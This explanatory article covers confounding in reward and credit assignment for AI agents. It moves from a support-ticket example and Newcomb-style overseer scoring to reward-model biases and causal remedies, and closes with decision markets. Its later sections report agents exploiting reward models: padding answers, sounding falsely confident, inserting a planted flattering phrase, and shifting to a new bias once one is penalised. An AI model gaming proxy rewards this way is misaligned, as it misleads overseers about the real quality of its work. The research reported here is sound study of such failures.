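# Confounding in outcome-based credit assignment for AI agents

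## How good outcomes can credit the wrong actions

Credit assignment is the task of deciding how much each action contributed to an outcome, so that training can reinforce or discourage the action. It is a central problem of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by acting and receiving rewards. The agent observes a situation, takes an action, and then faces a new situation that depends partly on what it did. Many agents today are language models that use tools to browse websites, write and run software, or deal with customers. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. The policy may be random, so that in the same situation the agent takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. An action's propensity is the probability with which the policy chose it in a given situation.

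To improve a policy, developers need a reward, which is a number that separates good attempts from bad ones. The easiest reward to build depends only on the outcome. It is 1 if the software passed its tests or the customer's problem went away, and 0 if not. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes the typical case for agents as ten to more than a hundred rounds of action with a single success-or-failure signal at the end. But the agent's action is only one of many causes of an outcome. When another cause also influences which action the agent takes, that cause is a confounder, and the action gets credit for the circumstances in which the agent tends to use it.

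### A support agent that escalates hard tickets

Take an agent that handles customer-support tickets. It can answer a ticket itself or escalate it to a human specialist. Of 1,000 tickets, half are easy and half are hard. The agent can judge difficulty fairly well from the customer's message, and it escalates 10% of the easy tickets and 90% of the hard ones. An easy ticket has an 80% chance of resolution if the agent answers it and a 90% chance if it escalates. For a hard ticket the chances are 30% and 40%. Escalation therefore helps by ten points on either kind of ticket. The records look like this:

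| | Agent answered | Agent escalated |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Easy tickets | 360 of 450 resolved (80%) | 45 of 50 resolved (90%) |
| Hard tickets | 15 of 50 resolved (30%) | 180 of 450 resolved (40%) |
| All tickets | 375 of 500 resolved (75%) | 225 of 500 resolved (45%) |

Someone who sees only the bottom row will conclude that escalation makes things worse by 30 points. Under either action, a hard ticket is 50 points less likely to be resolved than an easy one. Hard tickets make up 90% of escalated tickets and 10% of answered ones, a difference of 80 points. This difference lowers the resolution rate for escalated tickets by 40 points (80% of 50) relative to answered ones, and the real benefit of escalation raises it by 10, which leaves a gap of 30.

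A developer who rewards the agent according to the bottom row will train it to stop escalating. If it stops altogether, it will resolve 550 tickets in every 1,000, down from 600 now. Escalating every ticket would have resolved 650, not counting the cost of the specialists' time. The same mechanism can reward an action that has no effect. If the agent adds a stock apology mostly to easy tickets, the apology will appear to help.

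### Conditional and causal expectation

The 45% and the 75% are conditional expectations. The conditional expectation E[Y | A] is the average outcome Y in the cases where the agent in fact took action A. A developer deciding what to reinforce needs a different quantity, the causal expectation E[Y | do(A)]: the average outcome if somebody imposed A, whatever would otherwise have led to it. The "do" notation is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's. Write z for the confounder, here difficulty, and a for a particular action. Then the two quantities are

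E[Y | a] = Σ_z E[Y | a, z] P(z | a)

E[Y | do(a)] = Σ_z E[Y | a, z] P(z)

where Σ_z means a sum over the values of z. The second line is the adjustment formula. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set out the same pair for an agent with a hidden confounder, and the whole difference lies in the last term. The conditional expectation weights easy and hard tickets by their shares among the tickets that got this action. The causal expectation weights them by their shares among all tickets. For escalation, the first calculation is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the second is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. For answering, they are 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75 and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. After adjustment, escalation is ten points better, 0.65 against 0.55.

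Epidemiologists know the adjustment as standardisation. Hernán and Robins, in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), work it through for heart transplants in an imaginary family of twenty. Seven of the 13 people with transplants died and three of the seven without, so transplants look harmful. But nine of the 13 had been in critical condition beforehand, against three of the seven. Among critical patients the risk of death was two in three with or without a transplant, and among the others it was one in four either way. Weighted by the make-up of the whole family, the risk comes to 0.5 under both treatments. The apparent harm came entirely from who got the hearts. (Weighting each record by the inverse of its propensity gives the same answer.)

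A well-known real case has the same structure as the tickets example. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou et al., 2012) describes a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments on 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded 78% of the time and a small-puncture procedure 83%. But doctors knew the size of the stones and used the puncture mostly for small ones, which are less serious. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) reports that surgery succeeded in 93% of small-stone cases and the puncture in 87%; for large stones, the rates were 73% and 69%. Small stones made up 51% of all cases, so the adjustment formula gives success rates of about 83% for surgery and 78% for the puncture, the reverse of the raw rates.

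Statisticians call a reversal of this kind Simpson's paradox, and Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls it the Yule–Simpson paradox. Medical researchers call the underlying pattern, in which the reason for choosing a treatment also predicts the result, "confounding by indication", a term listed in *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers. An agent that escalates a ticket because it is hard creates this confounding, even if it is doing nothing wrong. The better the agent is at spotting hard tickets, the worse its escalations will look in the raw averages.

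### What the adjustment formula needs

Anyone with the records can compute the right-hand side of the formula by arithmetic. But *Causal Inference* requires three conditions for the result to equal the causal expectation, and calls them "often heroic" outside an experiment.

Conditional exchangeability is the assumption that most often fails. It requires that, among tickets of equal difficulty, those the agent escalated do not differ from those it answered in anything else that affects resolution. If the agent also tends to escalate angry customers, who are harder to satisfy, adjusting for difficulty alone still makes escalation look worse than it is. But if the agent escalates more in the afternoon and the hour has no bearing on resolution, z need not include the hour. Randomising the choice would make the assumption true by design. Without randomisation, no one can confirm it from the records.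 In the tutorial *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, Bulbulia (2024) advises researchers to assume that unmeasured common causes exist and to work out how strong they would have to be to overturn the finding.

Positivity requires that each action have a propensity above zero at every level of z. If the agent had escalated all the hard tickets, there would be no record of what happens when it answers one, and the 0.30 in the formula would have to be guessed. This condition is easier to check, since empty cells are visible in a table. Near-empty cells are also a problem because their estimates are imprecise. In the example, the figure for answering hard tickets is based on only 50 cases and has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, yet it gets half the weight in the adjusted 0.55.

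The remaining condition, consistency, requires the action to be the same thing each time it is taken. "Escalate" might send a ticket to a senior engineer by day and a trainee by night. The 0.65 would then be a blend of the two and may not hold under next month's rota. A related assumption, which *Causal Inference* discusses as the absence of interference, is that the action on one ticket does not affect the outcomes of other tickets. This is doubtful for the forecast of 650 resolutions, because specialists may well do worse work when their queue doubles.

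The variables in z must also be ones that the agent's action can't affect. Difficulty qualifies because it is settled before the agent acts, but the customer's mood after the reply doesn't, because the action may have changed it. If it did, holding mood fixed would hide part of the effect the developer wants to measure.

Without a record of difficulty, the bottom row of the table is equally compatible with a benefit of ten points, as here, and a harm of 30 points, which would be the effect if the agent had escalated at random. Zhang gives a cleaner example. A hidden coin flip determines which of two actions the agent takes, and every recorded attempt succeeds. In one possible world, action 1 would have succeeded in every case, while action 0 would have failed in exactly the cases where the agent took action 1. Action 1 then has an average effect of +1/2. If the two actions swap roles, the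 average effect is −1/2. The records are identical in both worlds, so no method, even with a bigger model or a better estimator, can recover even the sign of the credit from the visible history, the action and the reward alone. That requires outside information: a record of the hidden variable, an experiment, or a defensible assumption.

### Luck, reverse causation and the wrong outcome

Some misplaced credit is noise, as developers often describe it. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) gives the example of two people who buy lottery tickets with their favourite numbers, one of whom wins a million. The winner's choice of numbers came before the win, but both buyers had the same expected reward, so the difference between them is luck. The paper splits the total reward of an attempt into three parts: what the policy earns on average from that starting point, the effects of the agent's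 own actions, and the effects of chance events in the environment. For any given situation and action, the chance part averages zero, so averaging over repeated attempts removes it.

Averaging over more data does not remove confounding, because a confounder's contribution does not average to zero for a given action. In the ticket example, chance moves the measured gap of −30 points by about three points in a typical sample of 1,000 tickets, and by about 0.3 points in a sample of 100,000. As the sample grows, the estimate converges on the wrong value, and the developer becomes more confident that escalation does harm.

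A factor in the outcome is luck if it is unrelated to the choice of action. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard et al., 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly but wins because Megan, a teammate she has never met, is very good. A simple learning rule that rewards victory makes all of Alice's actions more likely, including her mistakes. Megan's skill is luck here because Alice did not know about it, so it had no influence on what she tried. Over many games with different partners, the undeserved credit would cancel out. But if Alice recognised strong partners and took wild shots only when playing with them, the undeserved credit for those shots would not cancel out, however many games she played.

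In reverse causation, the outcome, or an early sign of it, influences the action. If the support system lets the agent escalate after a customer has written back to complain, some escalations happen because the answer had already failed, and those failures count against escalation. The usual remedy is to compare only choices made before any result was known. This helps with reverse causation but does not remove confounding. Dynomight's blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* illustrates this with a company that sacks its chief executive. A falling share price can lead to the sacking, and measuring the price two years after a sacking this month addresses that possibility. But the comparison would still be confounded if a spiteful new owner wanted both to sack the executive and to run the company into the ground. In the ticket example, difficulty likewise precedes both the escalation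 and the result, so timestamps cannot reveal it.

Credit can also go to the wrong action when the causal estimate is correct but the outcome measured is the wrong one. Suppose the system counts a ticket as resolved when the customer does not write again within a week. Customers who give up would count as successes, so an action that drives people away would earn high credit. The estimate would be correct, because the action does cause customers to stop writing. *Causal Inference* gives an example in which two investigators analyse the same trial of antibiotics for plague in elderly patients. One finds that treatment cuts deaths by 95% and the other finds no effect, because the first counted deaths within one year and the second within a hundred years. Neither made a causal error, and adjusting for patient characteristics would not reconcile their results.

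### Vitamin D and mortality

People with low levels of vitamin D in their blood die sooner, an association that medicine has tested many times with experiments. *Vitamin D and Health Outcomes*, a review by Dalamaga, Emfietzoglou and colleagues (2026), reports that people in the lowest categories have roughly a 30–70% higher risk of death than those in the highest. Luck is not a plausible explanation, since *Estimating dose—response relationships for vitamin D with coronary heart disease* drew on 33 studies with 500,962 people and also found raised mortality at low levels. Someone who credited vitamin D with the difference would expect supplements to prevent a great many deaths.

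Trials that assigned supplements at random have found effects on mortality much smaller than the association. *Vitamin D Supplementation and Its Impact on Mortality and Cardiovascular Outcomes* pooled 80 of them, with about 163,000 participants, and found an odds ratio for death of 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 0.99. (An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.) The true effect may be even smaller. According to *Consensus Statement on Vitamin D Status Assessment and Supplementation*, adding the newest very large trials eliminated the 6–11% reduction in mortality that older pooled analyses had shown, possibly because the new trials recruited younger people. Dalamaga and colleagues cite a reduction of about 4–6% in adults aged 75 and over, or about six fewer deaths per 1,000, and no survival benefit between 50 and 74. The sources therefore disagree on whether the average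 effect is small or nil.

Confounding and reverse causation probably both contribute to the gap. Obesity, inactivity and little time in the sun go with low vitamin D, and obesity and inactivity shorten lives by other routes. Poor health can also lower vitamin D levels, for instance by keeping people indoors. Illness may raise levels too. *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for vitamin D* notes that some people may have very high levels because illness led them to take supplements. Genetic evidence avoids part of this problem, since later illness cannot change a person's genes. In 386,406 people, *Estimating dose—response relationships for vitamin D with coronary heart disease* found no association between genetically predicted vitamin D and death, with an odds ratio of 0.99 per 10 nanomoles per litre.

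Bias may not explain the whole gap, however. Many of the large trials enrolled people who already had enough vitamin D, while the excess risk is mainly among those with very little. Dalamaga and colleagues think that correcting a real deficiency may well prevent some deaths, and some genetic studies support this, though the largest does not. In the adjustment formula, a causal expectation is an average over some population P(z), and the trial populations contained few of the people whom a supplement was most likely to help. The trials could therefore show little benefit on average even if supplements prevent some deaths among people with a deficiency.

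## Choosing what to reward: the observed result or a prediction of it

A developer could give the support agent a reward of 1 for each resolved ticket and 0 for the rest. But customers may take a week to reply, or never reply, and many tasks have results that nobody will measure. Developers usually use a prediction instead, where a person or a program looks at what the agent did and scores it by how well things are likely to turn out. Whoever builds the predictor has to choose between the conditional expectation and the causal one, and that choice may affect how the agent acts.

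### An overseer who scores the agent

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, worked out when the choice matters. In this model an agent takes a single action a. An overseer, who may be a person or a piece of software, sees the action and perhaps something of the world, o, and then gives the agent a score. The agent cares only about the score. The overseer cares about U, the value of what happens in the world, and scores the action by estimating U in one of two ways:

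r = E[U | a, o]

r = E[U | do(a), o]

Both sides of the dispute agree that, once the agent has acted, the first formula gives the more accurate estimate of how much the agent achieved. But the score is also an incentive. An overseer who thinks that E[U | a] is the wrong quantity to maximise will not want to reward the agent for maximising it, and so may use the second formula instead.

The agent faces the same choice when it works out which action will earn the highest score R. It can compare actions by E[R | a], as in evidential decision theory, or by E[R | do(a)], as in causal decision theory. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split to what each theory requires of the possible states of the world that an agent considers when comparing actions. Evidential decision theory requires these states to be probabilistically independent of the action, while causal decision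 theory requires only that the action does not cause them.

The system therefore contains two decision theories, which may conflict. Suppose first that the overseer sees the result. A ticket that the overseer has seen resolved is worth 1 whether the agent answered it or escalated it, so both scoring formulas give the same number and the overseer's choice between them has no effect. The agent's choice still does. A causal agent expects a score of

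Σ_o P(o | do(a)) E[U | do(a), o] = E[U | do(a)]

by the law of total expectation, which says that an average of averages, properly weighted, is the overall average. The same step gives E[U | a] for an evidential agent. Either way, the agent pursues U according to its own theory.

Now suppose the overseer sees only the action. Each action then has a fixed score. It makes no difference whether the agent considers the score associated with an action or the score the action would cause, because the action affects the score directly and nothing else links them. The agent picks the action with the highest score under the overseer's formula.

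### Newcomb's problem

The two theories disagree most famously about Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, by Isaacs and Levinstein, states its standard form. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, or left the box empty if it expected you to take both.

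Let the predictor be right 90% of the time. The conditional expectations are

E[U | one box] = 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

E[U | two boxes] = 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

To calculate the causal expected values, let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. The choice can't change p, since the predictor has already acted. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p.

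By Oesterheld's result, if the overseer scores the agent by counting the money afterwards, an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes two, whatever formula the overseer had in mind. If the money instead goes into an account that the overseer never sees, an overseer who uses evidential expected value gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking two. Even a committed causal agent will then take one box, because doing so causes a higher score.

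| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Evidential scoring | Causal scoring |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The money | Evidential | One box | One box |
| The money | Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Only the choice | Evidential | One box | Two boxes |
| Only the choice | Causal | One box | Two boxes |

Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the overseer's judgement to determine the agent's choices should have the overseer assign the score before it learns anything new about the world. This makes the score less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer uses both the action and the result, the developers need to align both the overseer's decision theory and the agent's. The proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and how they extend to long sequences of actions remains an open question.

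### The case for each theory

The best argument for evidential decision theory is that people who follow it make more money in Newcomb's game. If 1,000 people play, those who take one box, as the theory recommends, leave with $900,000 on average, and those who take both leave with $101,000. A causal decision theorist knows this in advance and still takes both boxes. If the aim is to end up with more money, a method that reliably leaves people with less seems irrational.

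Causal decision theorists reply that the comparison is unfair, because the two groups faced different boxes. For most of those who took both, the opaque box was empty, and the rest got the million plus the extra $1,000. Someone who could see inside the opaque box would always advise taking both. On this view, the predictor rewards people for the kind of person they were when it made its prediction, and their later choice cannot change that.

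The causal side has a stronger argument in medical cases, where no predictor is involved. Suppose the early stage of a migraine causes a craving for chocolate, so people who eat chocolate often get a migraine soon afterwards, even though the chocolate doesn't cause it. Refusing the chocolate to avoid the headache would be silly. Yet the conditional expectation is worse for those who eat it, just as it is for escalated tickets. Dohrn (2015), in *Egan and Agents*, accepts that evidential decision theory misleads in Newcomb cases and proposes that the agent find a feature that matters to the outcome and is correlated with the act but causally independent of it. The agent then holds this feature fixed as a hypothesis when comparing acts. In the ticket example, the feature is difficulty.

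Evidential decision theorists can also answer the migraine case without changing their theory. A person who notices the craving already has evidence that a migraine is coming, and eating the chocolate adds none. An agent that has read a ticket and knows it is hard will compare E[Y | escalate, hard] = 0.40 with E[Y | answer, hard] = 0.30, and will escalate. Evidential and causal decision theory agree here once the agent conditions on everything that influenced its choice. Newcomb's problem is harder to handle this way because the predictor responds to the choice itself, or to something so close to it that the agent can't observe it separately.

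Researchers still disagree. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses Newcomb's problem in its study of learning agents and says that both theories misrepresent the causal structure of the situation. Oesterheld thinks the difference probably doesn't matter in most situations but may come up more often for AI, since software is easy to copy and a copy of an agent predicts it very well. For a developer with a queue of support tickets, the disagreement matters less than whether the overseer knows how hard the tickets are.

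### Repeating what worked

Many learning systems repeat actions that were followed by high rewards, without reasoning about causes. Psychologists call this rule the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent following it in a series of Newcomb-like problems comes to act as evidential decision theory recommends. The proof is trivial, because the average reward that followed an action estimates E[R | a], so an agent that picks the action with the best average maximises the conditional expectation.

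The agent's choice depends on which past cases it counts as similar. It will favour answering if it averages over all tickets in the records, but escalation if it averages over hard tickets only.

The choice of what to credit also matters. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep a running estimate of each action's value and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In its problems, the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes one box. Taking one box pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 5 + 10p. An agent that always takes one box earns 10 each time, and an agent that always takes both earns 5.

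A learner of this type cannot settle on taking one box, which is the better policy. If it nearly always takes one box, its rare experiments with two boxes yield about 15, so its estimate for two boxes rises and it takes them more often. The predictor adjusts to this change, and the learner ends up with a reward of 5. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy such a learner settles on must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action the policy uses is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. Taking two boxes is the only ratifiable policy here.

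This does not contradict the 2018 note. The learners in that line of work assign value to whole policies, or to whatever the agent chooses, so they learn that taking one box pays better, whereas Bell and colleagues' learners assign value to single actions drawn from a policy. In the standard version of the problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. This makes the environment an ordinary one for reinforcement learning, so the difficulty disappears.

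Some learners never converge to a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities you will probably be in and goes there, so the best policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin. A learner that favours one action at any given time and only occasionally tries the other can't converge to that policy. Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy as the agent, where a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. The learners kept cycling between moves, though the researchers could not prove that the cycling continues forever.

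Self-driving cars are a more practical example. Suppose a developer lets a car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, without other drivers knowing which. The experiment may correctly show that careful driving is better. But once thousands of careful cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off, so careful driving becomes slower and less safe than the experiment suggested. Something similar could happen with the support agent if customers discover that a certain phrase gets them a human. The trial would have measured the effect of escalating one ticket, but not the effect of being known to escalate, which the developer also needs to know. Bell and colleagues analysed small problems and simple value-based learners, and left the policy-gradient methods common in training language models to future work.

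### An overseer who knows less than the agent

In his 2019 model, Oesterheld assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Actual overseers rarely do, and this causes trouble much more often than predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem. For example, the agent has read the customer's message, but the program that scores the agent may have only a log entry marked "escalated" or "answered".

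Suppose the developer fits a predictor to the ticket records of the previous section, which do not include difficulty. Its scores are the raw averages, 0.45 for escalation and 0.75 for answering. An agent rewarded with these scores stops escalating, which lowers the resolution rate from 0.60 to 0.55. The agent may be able to tell that a specialist would help with a hard ticket, but this does not affect its behaviour because acting on it would not increase the reward.

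Replacing the agent's decision theory would not help, since the overseer sees only the action and its formula governs. Scores based on the causal expectations would make the agent escalate everything, but the developer can't compute them from records that leave out difficulty. If the records did include it, the plain conditional expectation for each kind of ticket would do just as well. (This assumes, as the example does, that nothing else confounds the choice.)

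Retraining the predictor later would not correct the mistake either. Once the agent has stopped escalating, there are no new escalated tickets to learn from, so the 0.45 would not change.

Partial information about the result reduces the penalty for escalation but may not remove it. Suppose that the overseer also sees a customer rating, good or bad, which matches the true result 80% of the time for every type of ticket. Given a good rating, the predictor estimates a 0.77 probability that the ticket was resolved if the agent escalated and 0.92 if it answered. Given a bad rating, the estimates are 0.17 and 0.43. The estimates differ because the rating leaves the result uncertain, so an accurate predictor still uses the action as evidence. On a hard ticket, the agent's expected score is 0.43 for escalating and 0.62 for answering. In this example, the rating must be right about 95% of the time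 before escalating a hard ticket has the higher expected score.

A developer with such a rating might do better to use it alone. On a hard ticket, escalation produces a good rating 44% of the time and answering 38%, so the raw rating is a noisy reward that at least favours the right action. The predictor is more accurate than the rating as an estimate of what happened, and it gives the agent a worse incentive. (Bets on the outcome of a decision raise the same problem, and economists dispute which of the two expectations their prices follow.)

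### What learned reward models pick up

Developers of language models use predictors of this kind on a large scale. A reward model is a learned predictor whose score for an answer serves as the reward in training. Its training data are usually comparisons, in which a person read two answers to the same prompt and picked one. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

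where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A lead of one point, for instance, corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

This procedure doesn't separate what caused a person's approval from what merely came with it. People like thorough answers, which tend to be long, so length predicts approval in the records. The developer needs to know how changing length alone would affect approval, written do(length), but the records only show that the two are associated. An agent trained on the score can then raise its score by adding length without adding substance.

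In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how reward models' preferences differ from people's on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to undo the change, so that both versions were rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. The presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

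The training data explain part of this. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. They picked the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time, but the models turned this slight preference into a strong one when everything else was roughly equal. The test covers only single questions in English, and 100 pairs per feature is a small sample, but the disagreement on jargon and vagueness is too large to be sampling error.

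Newer reward models still have such biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one then leading a standard benchmark. On school mathematics problems, it compared the models' scores for a wrong answer with their scores for a correct answer and for a padded version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. An old model scored padded answers higher. Several recent ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. When a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%, so an agent trained on those scores would learn to sound certain.

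Raters can also introduce confounding. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the prompt and the two answers as a treatment and the person's choice as its outcome. In much of the available data, the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like the jargon. Their expertise affects both the prompt and the choice, so it is a confounder, as difficulty is in the ticket records. A reward model trained without information about who is asking may therefore favour jargon for all users.

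Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on a public dataset where some prompts are requests for help and others are attempts to provoke harmful answers, with labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied how closely the rater's objective matched the type of prompt. When the match was perfect, as it is in the original data, all three of their models scored just under 55% on cases where the objective and prompt type didn't match, where guessing gives 50%. Every model improved as the match weakened, and a model designed to ignore prompt type did best under strong confounding. These models received each rater's objective as input, which a developer would rarely know.

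The same paper shows that correlation between two features that both matter can harm a reward model even when the ratings are unbiased. The researchers built preferences from truthfulness and instruction-following and varied the correlation between the two in training. On test data where the correlation was negative, accuracy was 64.5% for models trained with no correlation and 57.8% for those trained with a correlation of 0.9. On data like the training data, the figures were 69.3% and 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have revealed little of the harm. In the full public dataset, the correlation is 0.63.

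### Causal remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to add examples in which the suspect feature varies on its own. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to exaggerate it, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. The model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the gain came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1), while disagreement on length fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the models had not overvalued either feature to begin with. The added examples always put the feature in the rejected answer, which trains the model to treat it as bad whatever its true effect.

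This method requires a list of suspect features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the features that ought to matter. A language model names the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and writes versions of the answer that are better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to rank these versions correctly. Its training also includes pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the model should not reward differences in style between them.

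With one base model, the new method averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known better answers, compared with 82.5% for an earlier robust method. On safety questions, its accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 74.7% for the earlier method. On a test that rewords answers without changing their meaning, the new method did better on 21 of 23 types of rewording. In the Bradley–Terry setting, however, it did worse on difficult chat questions with the same base model, scoring 65.8% compared with 69.2% for the earlier method.

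The theory behind the rubrics is less secure than the results. The proof assumes perfect counterfactuals and that the irrelevant features do not depend on the relevant ones. But Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that making an answer clearer often changes its length, and they include the tied pairs partly to deal with this. Some of their further evidence is weaker because it relies on GPT-4 to choose between answers that different reward models had selected. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models used as judges favoured flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with roughly half for people.

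Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead change the training objective. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, they group answers by a suspect feature, such as length, and penalise the reward model if its scores are distributed differently across groups. To test this, they planted a false clue by putting the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in 20%. After training with an ordinary reward model, the agent used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. A single penalty across all answers reduced this share to 62.64%, while applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 19.78%.

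The penalty can also remove real information. In a film-review task with planted associations, the version that worked best against flattery cut accuracy on reviews mentioning acting from 71.8% to 60.6%, while the single penalty raised it to 86.2%. Wang and colleagues note that equal score distributions are only a necessary condition for a reward model to ignore a feature. For the support agent, the method would force escalated and answered tickets to have the same distribution of scores. That would remove escalation's false 30-point disadvantage, but also its real ten-point benefit. To use the method, someone has to know beforehand that the feature has no effect of its own.

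Work from 2026 pursues similar ideas by other means. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's representation into causal and non-causal parts, and reports scores that hardly vary with the length of mathematical answers (a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups). A standard reward model lost 11.4 points when a misleading prefix was present. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five style biases, including length and number of paragraphs, when the model produces its score, without retraining it. Fein and colleagues also adjust a trained model, by finding the direction in its activations that separates, say, padded from concise answers and subtracting it. This reduced the biases related to length, expressed uncertainty and answer position, but not those related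 to flattery or the style of particular language models, which did not correspond to any single direction.

All of these remedies rely on a researcher being able to rewrite a text answer and ask for a second judgement. If an agent escalated a ticket last month, nobody can go back and answer it instead, with the same customer in the same mood. A language model could predict what would have happened, but that prediction could be confounded in the same way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that better architectures are of limited help even for text, and that developers should collect preference data by controlled, randomised assignment.

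### When removing one bias strengthens another

A corrected reward model can pass its tests and still train a worse agent. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a popular reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in the answer. The answers became shorter but more confident in tone, and accuracy fell on open trivia questions while staying the same on multiple-choice questions. In the same training without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. The reward model had been crediting both length and confidence, and once longer answers no longer raised the reward, the agent learned to sound more confident instead.

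Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction of a reward model's bias from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The corrected model may score those answers accurately, but training pushes the agent towards answers that are rare in the set. Two reward models can also rank every pair of answers identically and still train different agents, because training depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. The researchers also reviewed 30 published remedies, and none came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

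They recommend testing each correction on answers from agents that have been optimised against the corrected score, starting from at least two different models. One way to do this with little compute is to sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score. The tester should then report changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness. This test can miss a shift towards a feature that nobody thought to measure. The full training experiment doesn't show how often such shifts occur, because it used only one small language model and one reward model. For the support agent, the equivalent test is to train it on the new score and then count how many tickets it resolves.

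## Choosing actions by forecasts: what decision markets show

An agent can choose an action by predicting the outcome of each option and taking the one with the best predicted outcome. The economist Robin Hanson has recommended this procedure to companies and governments since 1999, with predictions that come from people betting money. Like the agent's developers, the bettors find out only what followed the action that was taken. People have argued for more than ten years about whether such bets lead to good decisions, and the debate has produced small worked examples that show when an accurate forecast can still lead to the wrong action.

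### Futarchy and called-off bets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. If a contract that pays $1 in the event of war trades at $0.30, traders collectively put the chance of war at about 30%. In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes a form of government built on such prices. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law whenever betting market prices clearly indicated that it would raise that measure. The argument for this is that betting rewards knowledge, because people who know little lose money and stop trading. Prediction markets have beaten Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

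To estimate the effect of a proposal, an organiser opens two markets. Contracts in both pay according to later welfare, but one market's contracts count only if the proposal is adopted and the other's only if it is rejected. After trading, the organiser compares the two prices and adopts or rejects the proposal. The organiser then refunds the bets on the option not taken and pays the rest once the welfare outcome is known.

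Suppose a trader pays x for a contract that pays Y if action A goes ahead. The expected profit is

P(A) × (E[Y | A] − x)

because a refund brings neither profit nor loss. The trader breaks even at x = E[Y | A], the conditional expectation. The probability of the action affects how much a trader can make from a wrong price, but it doesn't affect which price is right.

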